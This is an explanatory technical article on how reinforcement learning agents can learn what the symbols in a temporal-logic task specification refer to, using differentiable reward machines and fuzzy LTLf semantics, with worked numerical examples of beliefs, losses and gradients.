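# Learning what a task specification's symbols refer to while learning the policy

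## The problem: a task written in symbols the agent cannot recognise

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment, acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to raise the total reward. When a task runs over many steps and the order of events matters, people often specify it in a formal language, as a temporal logic formula or a finite-state machine. The specification combines symbols, also called atomic propositions, which are basic statements such as "the agent is at the door" that are true or false at each step. Most methods that train agents on formal specifications assume that somebody also supplies a program that works out which symbols are true from the raw observation. A newer family of methods instead trains a classifier from observations to symbols alongside the policy, supervised only by the structure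 of the task and the rewards the agent collects. A successful policy does not prove that the classifier has learned the meanings the task's author intended, because an agent can sometimes earn full reward with two symbols swapped.

### A grid world with a memory problem

The standard example, from *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024), is a small grid world in the style of the video game Minecraft. Each cell is empty or holds a pickaxe, a gem, a door or lava. The agent has to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door at least once each, in any order. The gem is irrelevant to this task. In one version the agent observes an image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colour channels, which shows where it is on the grid. In an easier version it observes only its x and y coordinates. The experiments in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025), a later method in the same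 line, used both versions and gave similar reward curves in the two for the same task.

Neither kind of observation shows what happened earlier. Suppose the agent is standing on the door cell, with the pickaxe to its left and the lava to its right. It should go right if it has already been to the pickaxe, and left if it has already been to the lava. The image is the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on the image cannot act correctly in both.

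The reward in such a task is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on the whole sequence of states and actions since the episode began. Standard reinforcement learning models the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the reward depends only on the current state and action, so the usual algorithms do not apply directly.

For this task, the agent only needs to remember which of the three places it has visited so far. There are 2³ = 8 possibilities, so a machine with eight states can keep track of them, and the agent can act on the pair (current image, machine state). If the machine is updated correctly, this pair is Markovian again, so ordinary algorithms work on it. One could instead train a recurrent neural network to build up a memory from experience. This requires no knowledge of the task, but as Umili and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees that the features the network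 extracts are Markovian.

### Symbols and the labelling function

The update requires symbols, and the example has five: pickaxe, gem, door, lava and empty-cell. The *labelling function* L is the true, intended mapping from observations to symbols. It returns "door" for an image of the agent on the door cell. Applying it to each image of an episode in turn gives a sequence of symbols, called a trace.

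Definitions of the labelling function vary slightly. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), it returns the set of all symbols true in a state, which may contain several or none. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, define it on transitions (a state, an action and the next state), because one of their symbols is true only when a robot digs on a square with gold. Under any definition, the function has to keep enough information for the task. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) requires that the trace determine the reward and the end of the episode. A function that returned "item" for both the pickaxe and the door would fail this requirement, because the trace would not show whether the agent had been to both or to one of them twice.

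### From formula to reward machine

Linear temporal logic is ordinary propositional logic ("and", "or", "not") with extra operators for time. Its standard form describes infinite sequences. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, studied the version for sequences that end, known as LTLf, which suits an agent whose episodes end. Four operators matter here:

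- F φ, "eventually": φ is true now or at some later step.
- G φ, "always": φ is true now and at every later step.
- X φ, "next": there is a next step, and φ is true at it.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.

Only the last two are basic. "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ". The running task becomes

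F pickaxe ∧ F lava ∧ F door.

Other patterns are just as short. F(pickaxe ∧ F door) requires the agent to get the pickaxe and then reach the door, G ¬lava forbids lava for the whole episode, and ¬lava U door requires the agent to reach the door without touching lava on the way.

An LTLf formula is true or false of a finished trace, but an agent needs to track its progress during the trace. It can do this with a *task automaton*, a deterministic finite automaton that exists for every LTLf formula and is equivalent to it. The automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and incoming symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton ends in one of them exactly when the trace satisfies the formula. In the worst case the automaton is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, but in practice it is often quite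 small, according to Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo in *Grounding LTLf Specifications in Image Sequences*.

For the running task the eight automaton states are the eight possible sets of visited places. A gem or an empty cell changes nothing, and neither does a second visit to the same place. The single accepting state is the one in which all three visits are done, and once there the automaton stays there. A short episode runs like this:

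| Step | Symbol | Visited so far (automaton state) | Visits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty-cell | none | 3 |
| 2 | pickaxe | pickaxe | 2 |
| 3 | empty-cell | pickaxe | 2 |
| 4 | door | pickaxe, door | 1 |
| 5 | gem | pickaxe, door | 1 |
| 6 | lava | pickaxe, door, lava | 0 |

A *Moore machine* is an automaton that also emits an output in each state. It is a tuple (P, Q, O, q₀, δₜ, δₒ) of input symbols P, states Q, outputs O, a start state q₀, a transition function δₜ from a state and a symbol to the next state, and an output function δₒ from states to outputs. A plain automaton is a Moore machine with two outputs, accept and reject. A Moore machine whose outputs are rewards is a *reward machine*. In the running example, the reward depends on the distance to the accepting state, so the eight states share four reward values. One state has three visits left, three states have two, three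 have one, and one has none. Li and colleagues attach the reward to the transition instead of the state, which doesn't affect the argument.

With the pieces in place, the reward at step t is a composition of two functions. The labelling function turns the observations s₁, …, sₜ into symbols, and the machine turns the symbols into a state and the state into a reward:

qₜ = δₜ(qₜ₋₁, L(sₜ)),  rₜ = δᵣ(qₜ),

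where δᵣ is the output function that returns rewards.

### What the agent has and what it lacks

Umili and colleagues give their agent the Moore machine for the task, the observations and the reward at each step, and withhold L. The agent therefore knows every transition that "pickaxe" causes in the machine, but not what a pickaxe looks like. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) make the same division in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, with a formula in place of the machine and many tasks instead of one.

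The agent therefore observes the images that enter the composition above and the rewards that come out. It also knows the second function, the machine, but not the first, which maps images to symbols. The task is to learn this first function with a neural classifier, the *grounder*, whose predictions reproduce the rewards when passed through the machine. The literature calls this semi-supervised symbol grounding because the supervision applies only to the output of the logic, and no single image is ever labelled, for example as "pickaxe".

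The reward gives the agent little evidence about what the symbols refer to. When the agent first steps onto a cell in an episode that raises the reward by one level, it can infer that the cell was the pickaxe, the lava or the door, but not which. Later rewards do not help, because the task treats the three alike. Swapping their meanings would leave every reward unchanged, so this task is a case of what researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

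The agent is not given a labelling function because writing one is laborious, even though the task's author understands the symbols. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that the user of a reward machine has to create a suitable function by hand for each environment and task. They instead drop the labels and put conditions on the observation into the machine's transitions, as symbolic formulas. This is attractive when the observation is a pair of coordinates, since "x = 3 and y = 1" is easy to write and read. It looks much less attractive for an image, where the condition would range over 12,288 pixel values. The usual way to get a labelling function for images is to train a classifier on many labelled examples, and semi-supervised grounding is meant to avoid the work of labelling them.

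In a related problem, the agent already has a detector for each symbol, but the detector makes mistakes. Li and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose slush-covered camera cannot reliably detect a red light. A typical detector returns a probability for each symbol, and the agent must track the machine's state despite the errors. It can round each probability to true or false, which discards the uncertainty. Or it can keep a probability for every machine state and update it at each step as if the errors were independent, which they are not. Li and colleagues show the problem with a robot that has to find gold and deliver it to a depot. Suppose the detector gives a worthless square a 0.3 chance of being gold. If the robot digs there five times, the independent update puts the chance that it now holds gold at 1 − 0.7⁵, about 0.83, although digging in the same square again does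 not make finding gold more likely. Their own algorithm predicts the machine's state directly instead of individual symbols.

The definitions of the two problems overlap, because Li and colleagues also hide the true labelling function from the agent and allow that the approximate detector might itself learn online. The errors differ, though. A noisy gold detector mislabels particular squares, but it still detects gold, because somebody built or trained it to. A grounder that starts from random weights has no initial link between symbols and objects. It can group images correctly and consistently and still have "pickaxe" and "door" the wrong way round, which methods for handling noise do not address.

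### One symbol at a time

Nearly all of this work assumes that exactly one symbol is true at each step. This is often called the Declare assumption, after a modelling language built on it. It comes from business process modelling, where each instant in a trace records the execution of one activity. Fionda and Greco study the logic of such traces in *LTL on Finite and Process Traces*. The grid world is designed to satisfy the assumption. Each cell holds at most one item, and the fifth symbol, empty-cell, is true when the agent is on a cell without one.

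Assuming that exactly one symbol is true at each step turns grounding into classification. With n symbols the grounder has n classes, and a standard softmax output layer returns a probability for each, summing to one. The assumption also simplifies the formulas. "Eventually" (F) includes the present step, so without the assumption F(pickaxe ∧ F door) would be true if the agent reached both at once. When symbols exclude each other, the agent has to reach the door strictly after the pickaxe, which is what the author of a sequence task normally wants.

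Pannacci and colleagues state that assuming symbols are never true together loses no generality, because one can treat every subset of the original symbols as a symbol of a new, larger alphabet. This is logically correct, but it makes learning harder. If n symbols can be true together, the grounder needs up to 2ⁿ classes, which is 32 for five symbols and 1,024 for ten. Many combinations will turn up rarely, and the grounder has to learn each one as a separate class from the same sparse rewards. Pannacci and colleagues avoid this problem in their own tests. One of their environments is a continuous plane with coloured circular zones, and they place the zones so that they never overlap, whereas earlier users of that environment allowed overlaps.

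The other solution is to give the grounder a separate yes-or-no output for each symbol. Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo tried this on sequences of handwritten digits, where the two symbols were "zero" and "one". They added black images for "neither" and superimposed digits for "both", and their method still classified sequences better than a purely neural baseline. The test used only two symbols and sequences of at most four images, so it is weak evidence that the method would work with ten symbols in an environment the agent has to explore for itself.

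### Where the problem comes from

The name comes from *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, in which Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols of a formal system could mean anything except through other, equally meaningless symbols. He compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. The reinforcement learning version is narrower, because whoever wrote the task knows what the symbols mean and the agent has to recover that meaning. Like Harnad's dictionary, the agent's task automaton relates symbols only to one another, and the rewards are its only connection to the outside world.

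Umili's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Discovering logical knowledge in non-symbolic domains*, distinguishes three cases by what the agent knows in advance. The agent may have neither the grounding nor the symbolic description of the domain, the description without the grounding, or an imperfect grounding without the description. The running example is the second case. According to Umili and colleagues, only one earlier work had addressed this case in reinforcement learning, a 2020 method by Kuo, Katz and Barbu that builds a neural network with the same structure as the formula, using one module for each symbol and operator. The network learns to follow instructions, but it has no readable mapping from observations to symbols, so nobody can check which observations it associates with "door".

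The digit experiments of 2023 did learn such a mapping, from fixed collections of image sequences. In the same year *Visual Reward Machines*, by Umili, Argenziano and colleagues, extended the idea to reinforcement learning. It made the labelling function a learnable part of the reward machine, whereas earlier work had relied on the user to supply it. The experiments used the grid described above with a different task, which was to collect the pickaxe and the gem in any order, then go to the door, and never touch the lava. In a first test on 40 prerecorded episodes, the grounder could not reliably distinguish the pickaxe from the gem, which are interchangeable in that task, but the system still predicted the rewards correctly. In a second test the agent gathered its own data as it learned, and it outperformed an agent with a recurrent network for memory, though over only three runs of 1,000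 episodes each.

*Neural Reward Machines* (2024) extended the approach from images to any kind of observation and added an algorithm that finds, before training, the ways a task's symbols can be confused. Both systems depend on writing the reward machine as a series of matrix multiplications, so that an error in the predicted reward can be used to correct the grounder.

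## Making the task automaton pass reward errors back to the classifier

A program normally tracks a task automaton by looking up the current state and incoming symbol in a table, which gives the next state. This works with a labelling function, which returns one definite symbol. The grounder returns a probability for each symbol, so the program would have to pick the most likely one before the lookup. Suppose the grounder gives an image 0.6 for "pickaxe" and 0.3 for "door". If training raises the 0.6 to 0.61, the program still picks "pickaxe", moves to the same state and predicts the same reward. The predicted reward therefore has a derivative of zero with respect to the grounder's output almost everywhere. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the error with respect to that weight, so it would almost never change the grounder's weights.

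The solution is to replace the lookup with multiplication. *Neural Reward Machines*, by Umili and colleagues, did this for reinforcement learning. *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) gives the current version of the equations and uses the same layer to classify image sequences and to train agents.

### The automaton as a set of matrices

In the shortest task where order matters, the agent has to reach the pickaxe and then the door, written F(pickaxe ∧ F door). The symbols are pickaxe, door and empty. The automaton has three states: *start*, *halfway* (the agent has been to the pickaxe) and *done*. Each state becomes a one-hot vector, a row of three numbers with a 1 in the state's own position and 0 elsewhere, so start is (1, 0, 0), halfway is (0, 1, 0) and done is (0, 0, 1).

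Three objects then describe the whole machine. The initial-state vector μ is (1, 0, 0), because every episode begins in start. The transition function becomes one matrix T[σ] for each symbol σ, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. In the notation of *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (2025), which uses the same layer to predict how business processes will continue, a 1 in row i and column j of T[σ] means that σ takes the automaton from state i to state j. For the pickaxe-then-door task, the rows are:

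| Current state | Row of T[pickaxe] | Row of T[door] | Row of T[empty] |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| halfway | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| done | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

Reaching the door in the start state changes nothing, because the agent still needs the pickaxe first, and nothing leads out of done.

The third object is the output matrix R, with a row for each state and a column for each possible reward. Here the columns are "no reward" and "reward", and the rows are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

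Other reward schemes change only R. Pannacci and colleagues use three outputs, 1, 0 and −1, where −1 is for *dead* states, from which no accepting state is reachable, such as the state after touching forbidden lava. They find the dead states by computing which states can reach an accepting state and taking the rest. The grid-world task with eight states, five symbols and four reward levels needs a T of 5 × 8 × 8 = 320 entries, of which 40 are ones, and an R of 8 × 4 = 32 entries, of which eight are ones.

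Multiplying a one-hot row by a matrix picks out one row of that matrix. For example, (1, 0, 0) T[pickaxe] = (0, 1, 0), which is the move from start to halfway. When the symbols are certain, multiplication gives the same result as the lookup.

### Tracking a belief over states

When the symbols are uncertain, the layer keeps a probability for every state, called a belief, instead of a single state. Let pₜ[σ] be the probability that the grounder gives to symbol σ at step t, and bₜ the belief after that step. The equations are

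b₀ = μ

bₜ = Σσ pₜ[σ] · (bₜ₋₁ T[σ])

r̂ₜ = bₜ R,

where r̂ₜ is a vector with a predicted probability for each reward. For every symbol in the alphabet, the update computes where the automaton would go if that symbol were the true one. It weights each result by the symbol's probability and adds them up. The probabilities in the sum are the grounder's direct outputs, so a small change in any of them changes the belief smoothly.

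Suppose the agent takes two steps. The grounder gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the first image and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) for the second, in the order pickaxe, door, empty.

| Step | Symbol | Old belief × matrix | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pickaxe | (0, 1, 0) | 0.6 | (0, 0.6, 0) |
| 1 | door | (1, 0, 0) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0, 0) |
| 1 | empty | (1, 0, 0) | 0.1 | (0.1, 0, 0) |
| | **new belief** | | | **(0.4, 0.6, 0)** |
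| 2 | pickaxe | (0, 1, 0) | 0.2 | (0, 0.2, 0) |
| 2 | door | (0.4, 0, 0.6) | 0.7 | (0.28, 0, 0.42) |
| 2 | empty | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.1 | (0.04, 0.06, 0) |
| | **new belief** | | | **(0.32, 0.26, 0.42)** |

Multiplying the last belief by R gives (0.58, 0.42), so the layer predicts a reward with probability 0.42.

That figure is 0.6 × 0.7, the probability of "pickaxe" at the first step times that of "door" at the second, because no other pair of symbols leads to done. In general, the belief in a state is the sum, over all symbol sequences that end there, of the product of each sequence's symbol probabilities. The update computes this sum without listing the sequences. An episode of 30 steps with five symbols has 5³⁰ possible sequences, about 9 × 10²⁰, but the update needs only around 10,000 multiplications for the eight-state grid-world machine.

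This is a *probabilistic finite automaton*, an automaton whose transitions have probabilities. A deterministic automaton is the special case in which they are all 0 or 1. A probabilistic finite automaton closely resembles a recurrent neural network, which updates a hidden vector at each step by matrix multiplication. *DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as the 2026 one, used this similarity to learn unknown automata from strings labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The third number in the automaton's vector is the probability that the task is done, whereas nobody can tell what the third number in an ordinary recurrent network's hidden vector stands for. Treating the automaton's numbers as probabilities is a design choice, and some methods use fuzzy degrees of truth instead.

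Multiplying the probabilities treats the symbols at different steps as independent, the assumption that failed in the gold-digging example of Li and colleagues. Here too, the belief that the agent has been to the pickaxe rises while the agent stands still on a cell that the grounder is unsure about. The error disappears as the grounder's probabilities approach 0 or 1. Early in training, when the probabilities are far from both, the beliefs can be badly wrong.

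### The loss and the parameters it changes

Each episode gives a sequence of observations and a sequence of rewards. Training compares the predicted and the received reward with the cross-entropy loss, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the layer gave to the reward actually received, summed over the steps:

loss = −Σₜ ln r̂ₜ[rₜ].

This formula treats the reward as a class label, so the machine needs a finite list of possible rewards. The loss covers only the output after the last image in the image-classification version, but it covers every step in reinforcement learning.

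Suppose the agent in the example received a reward only after the second of its two steps. After the first step, the layer predicts "no reward" with probability 1, because no single symbol can finish the task, so this step adds nothing to the loss. The second step adds −ln 0.42, about 0.87.

Training changes only the grounder's weights, which start out random. Umili and colleagues fill μ, T and R with the known automaton and freeze them, so the error passes back through these matrices to the grounder without changing them. In one of their 2026 experiments, the model recognises events in staged surveillance videos using an automaton with three states and 32 symbols. All 258,884 trainable parameters belong to the image classifier.

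A frozen automaton can also help with rare rewards. In its test on prerecorded 30-step episodes, *Visual Reward Machines* compares its model with an image classifier followed by an ordinary recurrent network, trained end to end. The recurrent model classified only 40% of the sequences correctly and almost never predicted −1 or −2, the rarest rewards in the data. The imbalance did not affect the model with the automaton, probably because that model did not have to learn the rewards. Once the symbols are right, the matrices produce rare rewards as reliably as common ones. The test set held only eight episodes, so the 40% is a rough figure.

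### What the softmax temperature is for

The published equations also use a softmax to compute the matrices from tables of parameters θ, for example T = softmax(θ/τ). This matters mainly when the automaton is unknown. The softmax turns each row of θ into positive numbers that sum to one, so the row is a valid set of probabilities. The temperature τ lies between 0 and 1. At τ = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and as τ approaches 0, each row approaches a one-hot vector.

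This is useful when gradient descent has to find the automaton itself. Learning needs smooth probabilities, but the finished automaton should have definite transitions. Umili and Capobianco therefore start at τ = 1 and multiply the temperature by a constant below 1 after every pass through the data. Starting at a low temperature can prevent the model from learning properly, and rounding only at the end can produce an automaton that behaves differently from the trained network. The smooth model and its rounded version were already equally accurate at a temperature of about 0.8. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* also applies the same temperature to the grounder's output, which pushes the grounder towards a single symbol at each step.

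With a known automaton, the rows are one-hot from the start, so the temperature is unnecessary, as Umili and colleagues pointed out in 2024. The 2026 paper makes the same point but keeps the softmax in its equations for uniform notation, stating that it does not affect the predictions. That is true only if the temperature is low or the code skips the softmax. At τ = 1, the row (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.58, 0.21, 0.21), and a one-hot row over eight states keeps only 0.28 on the correct state.

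The error adds up over the steps. If μ and T in the pickaxe-then-door example went through a softmax at τ = 1, the belief in done would reach only 0.50 instead of 1, even if the grounder were completely certain and right about both images. At τ = 0.1 the row becomes roughly (0.9999, 0.00005, 0.00005), and the error is negligible. A learned automaton can work with τ = 0.8 because training can push its parameters far apart, whereas the zeros and ones of an injected automaton always differ by exactly one. When the automaton is known, the simplest fix is to use its matrices directly, without the softmax.

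### The backward pass by hand

The loss in the rewarded episode is −ln 0.42, where 0.42 is the belief in done. Its derivative with respect to that belief is −1/0.42, about −2.38. The rest of the calculation goes backward through the steps of the forward pass.

The belief in done is the belief in halfway after step 1 (0.6) times the probability of "door" at step 2 (0.7). The derivative is therefore −2.38 × 0.6 ≈ −1.43 with respect to the probability of "door" at step 2, and −2.38 × 0.7 ≈ −1.67 with respect to the earlier belief in halfway. That earlier belief was the initial belief of 1 in start times the probability of "pickaxe" at step 1, so the derivative with respect to the probability of "pickaxe" is also −1.67. Sending the error back through the steps this way is called backpropagation through time.

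Both derivatives are negative, so raising either probability would lower the loss. They push the grounder to raise the probability of "pickaxe" for the first image (−1.67) and of "door" for the second (−1.43). The push is slightly stronger for the first image because each derivative equals −1 divided by the current probability, and 0.6 is smaller than 0.7. The other four probabilities don't directly affect the belief in done, because the zeros in the matrices remove them from its calculation. They still fall, because each image's probabilities must sum to one.

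The gradients one layer further back, on the raw scores that the grounder's softmax turns into probabilities, are (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) for the first image and (0.2, −0.3, 0.1) for the second. Supervised training would give exactly these gradients if somebody had labelled the first image "pickaxe" and the second "door", so one reward and the automaton have provided the same training signal as two labels. A single gradient step of size 1 on the raw scores would raise the predicted probability of the reward from 0.42 to 0.58.

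### What the reward leaves open

This worked so well because the episode was as informative as possible. Of the nine two-symbol sequences, only pickaxe–door earns the reward. Most episodes have several possible explanations, and the gradient is then divided among them.

Consider the same two steps and the same grounder outputs, but without a reward. Eight sequences now explain what happened:

- pickaxe–pickaxe and pickaxe–empty
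- door–pickaxe, door–door and door–empty
- empty–pickaxe, empty–door and empty–empty

The loss is −ln 0.58, about 0.54, and its gradient lowers the probability of "pickaxe" for the first image and of "door" for the second. For the first image, the lost probability must go to "door" or "empty", and the episode provides no evidence for either. The softmax gradient divides the upward push in proportion to the current probabilities, so "door" gets three times as much as "empty" only because it started at 0.3 rather than 0.1.

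A longer rewarded episode can be ambiguous as well. Suppose the agent steps on an empty cell, then the pickaxe, then the door, and the loss covers only the final output. Seven of the 27 possible sequences of three symbols finish the task. Let the grounder give (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the first image, (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) for the second and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) for the third, so that it is wrong about the first two. The layer predicts the reward with probability 0.494, made up as follows:

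| Sequence that earns the reward | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| pickaxe–empty–door | 0.294 | 60% |
| pickaxe–pickaxe–door | 0.084 | 17% |
| pickaxe–door–door | 0.042 | 9% |
| door–pickaxe–door | 0.042 | 9% |
| empty–pickaxe–door (the true one) | 0.014 | 3% |
| pickaxe–door–pickaxe | 0.012 | 2% |
| pickaxe–door–empty | 0.006 | 1% |

The gradient pulls each image's probabilities towards their averages over these seven sequences, weighted by each sequence's share. For the first image, it pulls "pickaxe" from 0.60 towards 0.89, which makes the grounder more confident that an empty cell is a pickaxe. The third image improves, with "door" pulled from 0.70 towards 0.96. The supervision is indirect because the grounder's current predictions determine which of the possible explanations the update reinforces, so a wrong prediction that happens to fit the reward can become more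 entrenched.

More detailed rewards rule out some of the explanations. If the loss covers every step, the absence of a reward at step 2 eliminates the three sequences that begin with pickaxe–door, which leaves four. If the reward also rises when the agent reaches halfway, only empty–pickaxe–door and door–pickaxe–door remain. The reward cannot distinguish these two, because neither empty nor door moves the automaton out of start.

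This is why Umili and colleagues use distance-based rewards in the eight-state grid-world task. If the agent were rewarded only for finishing that task, the grounder could learn from a successful episode only that the last observation was a pickaxe, a door or lava, and nothing about the earlier observations. They add that unsuccessful episodes would provide no feedback at all, which is slightly too strong, since the unrewarded episode above has a loss of 0.54 and a nonzero gradient. Pannacci and colleagues more accurately say that such episodes provide little supervision. The feedback does shrink quickly as tasks get longer, because an untrained grounder then puts very little belief on done and already predicts "no reward" almost perfectly. A grounder that labelled every image "empty" would predict all unrewarded episodes without error.

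The method can still work because one grounder has to account for all the episodes together. Call the three images in the last example A, B and C. If the agent sees only B and then C in a second episode and is rewarded, B must be the pickaxe and C the door. If B followed by A brings no reward, A is not a door, and if A followed by C brings no reward, A is not a pickaxe either. That leaves only "empty" for A, so the agent can identify all three images without labels or rewards for partial progress. However, the agent has to collect such episodes itself, with a policy it is still learning.

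The argument also relies on a task that treats the pickaxe and the door differently. In the grid world's any-order task, the classifier could not learn to tell the two apart, however many episodes it trained on.

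## Choosing how to relax the temporal formula

The matrix layer makes a task automaton differentiable by replacing its single current state with probabilities over all states. Researchers have relaxed temporal logic in other ways, some of which need no automaton. These methods can give different values for the same episode, train the grounder on different observations and run at very different speeds. Most of the evidence on them comes from classifying fixed sequences of images by whether they satisfy a formula, which is a simpler problem than reinforcement learning.

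### Automata with formulas on their transitions

The matrix layer reads exactly one symbol per step. In a *symbolic automaton*, each transition has a guard, a propositional formula such as "door and not lava", and the automaton follows the transition whose guard is true. This is convenient when several symbols can be true at once, because the single guard "door" covers every combination that includes a door, whereas a one-symbol automaton may need a separate symbol for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of n symbols.

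Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt (2024), in *NeSyA*, joined symbolic automata to a neural classifier under probabilistic semantics. At each step their system computes the probability that each guard is true, puts these probabilities in a transition matrix and multiplies the current belief by it. A guard's probability is the total probability of the truth assignments that satisfy it, a calculation known as weighted model counting. For example, if the grounder gives 0.7 for "door" and 0.4 for "lava" as independent yes-or-no outputs, the guard "door or lava" has probability 0.28 + 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.82, the sum over the three of four possible cases in which it is true. The number of cases doubles with every symbol, so Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026), who tested NeSyA in *Time to Reason*, compiled each guard in advance into a circuit that adds up the cases without listing them. The system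 still has to evaluate these circuits at every step.

The result is exact only if the probabilities account for the symbols being mutually exclusive. In the two-step example of the previous section, the grounder gave pickaxe, door and empty probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) at the first step and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) at the second, and the matrix layer put the probability of finishing pickaxe-then-door at 0.42. If a symbolic automaton treated "pickaxe" and "door" as independent, it would allow the agent to be at both at once, and the probability would rise to 0.53.

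For symbols that exclude each other, Umili and Capobianco, who wrote the 2026 *DeepDFA* paper with Argenziano, prefer the one-symbol automaton because it builds in exclusivity without complicating the transitions. They also show that n basic statements require 2ⁿ symbols only in the worst case. Their surveillance-video task has nine basic statements about two people, which could in principle combine in 512 ways. But each person is in exactly one of four conditions (inactive, active, walking or running), and the two are either close together or not, so only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations are possible.

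### Fuzzy automata

In the 2023 digit experiments, Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo used a symbolic automaton with fuzzy degrees of truth instead of probabilities. The automaton is in a state if it was in some previous state *and* the guard leading from there was true, *or* if the same holds for another previous state. For degrees of truth a and b, the fuzzy version computes "and" as ab and "or" as a + b − ab.

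In the two-step example, this gives 0.32 for start, 0.246 for halfway and 0.42 for done. The exact beliefs are 0.32, 0.26 and 0.42. The agent can be halfway because it reached the pickaxe at the first step and then failed to reach the door, or because it reached the pickaxe only at the second step. These cannot both happen, but the fuzzy "or" subtracts an overlap between them, so the halfway value is too low. The three values sum to 0.986, and the total can shrink further at every step. The gradient still reaches all the observations that could change the outcome, and the fuzzy version avoids weighted model counting.

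### Evaluating the formula without an automaton

All these methods must build the automaton before training. The standard construction first produces a nondeterministic automaton, whose states correspond to sets of subformulas, so n subformulas can require 2ⁿ states. Making it deterministic can require one state for every set of those states, or 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is more than four billion for n = 5. Automata for ordinary tasks are far smaller but can still grow quickly. Visiting ten places in any order takes 1,024 states, and with an eleventh symbol for "empty", the transition matrices hold about 11.5 million entries.

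*T-ILR* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2025) instead evaluates the formula directly. It takes the grounder's outputs as the values of the symbols at each step and works up from the formula's smallest parts to the whole. "Eventually φ" becomes a fuzzy "or" over the values of φ from the current step to the end, and "always φ" becomes a fuzzy "and" over the same values. The value of the whole formula at the first step is the degree to which the sequence satisfies it. For ten places and 30 steps, this takes only a few hundred operations.

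Their T-ILR system uses Gödel semantics, in which "and" is the minimum and "or" the maximum. It adds a layer that looks for the smallest change to the network's outputs that would make the logical rule fully true, including the rule that links the formula to the label. The 2026 framework, ∂LTLf, drops this layer and lets the user choose among three semantics:

| Semantics | a and b | a or b |
|---|---|---|
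| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) |

All three define "not a" as 1 − a and agree with ordinary logic when every value is 0 or 1, but they differ on values in between. For example, we can evaluate F(pickaxe ∧ F door) on the two-step example under Gödel semantics. "Eventually door" is max(0.3, 0.7) = 0.7 at the first step and 0.7 at the second. Combining it with "pickaxe" gives min(0.6, 0.7) = 0.6 at the first step and min(0.2, 0.7) = 0.2 at the second. The formula's value is the larger of these, 0.6.

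Some of the differences from 0.42 depend on how the author writes the formula. The version F(pickaxe ∧ X F door) rules out reaching both at once. When symbols exclude each other, this changes neither the meaning nor the automaton, but it can change the fuzzy values:

| Method | F(pickaxe ∧ F door) | F(pickaxe ∧ X F door) |
|---|---|---|
| One-symbol probabilistic automaton | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gödel | 0.60 | 0.60 |
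| Product | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.60 | 0.30 |

With the stricter formula, product semantics matches the exact probability because the agent can succeed in only one way. On the previous section's three-image sequence, where there are several ways to succeed, product semantics gives 0.517 instead of the exact 0.494 because it treats those ways as independent, although most rely on the same image of a door. Product and Gödel semantics can also give an impossible task a positive probability. An agent cannot visit three separate places in two steps, so the automaton gives this task probability 0. If the grounder gives each of five symbols probability 0.2 at both steps, product semantics gives the task 0.047 and Gödel semantics gives it 0.2.

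The way a formula is written can change its value even without exclusive symbols. Andreoni and colleagues prove that the standard LTLf identities among the temporal operators all hold under Gödel semantics, but that some fail under product and Łukasiewicz semantics. One that fails involves "weak until", which is like "until" but does not require the second condition ever to become true. In ordinary logic, "a weak until b" is the same as "a until b, or always a". On a two-step sequence where a is 0.5 then 0.4 and b is 0.6 then 0.7, the direct definition gives 0.764 under product semantics and the rewritten one gives 0.792. Under Łukasiewicz semantics, the direct definition gives 1 and the rewritten one gives 0.8.

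### Which observations the gradient reaches

Gödel semantics is the most faithful to the logic, but it trains the grounder poorly. In the two-step example, its value of 0.6 is the probability of "pickaxe" in the first image. If the episode earns the reward, the loss is −ln 0.6, and its derivative is −1.67 with respect to that probability and zero with respect to the probability of "door" in the second image. The probabilistic automaton gave −1.67 and −1.43, so the reward trained the grounder on both images. Under Gödel semantics, the second image gets a gradient only once the probability of "pickaxe" in the first has risen above 0.7.

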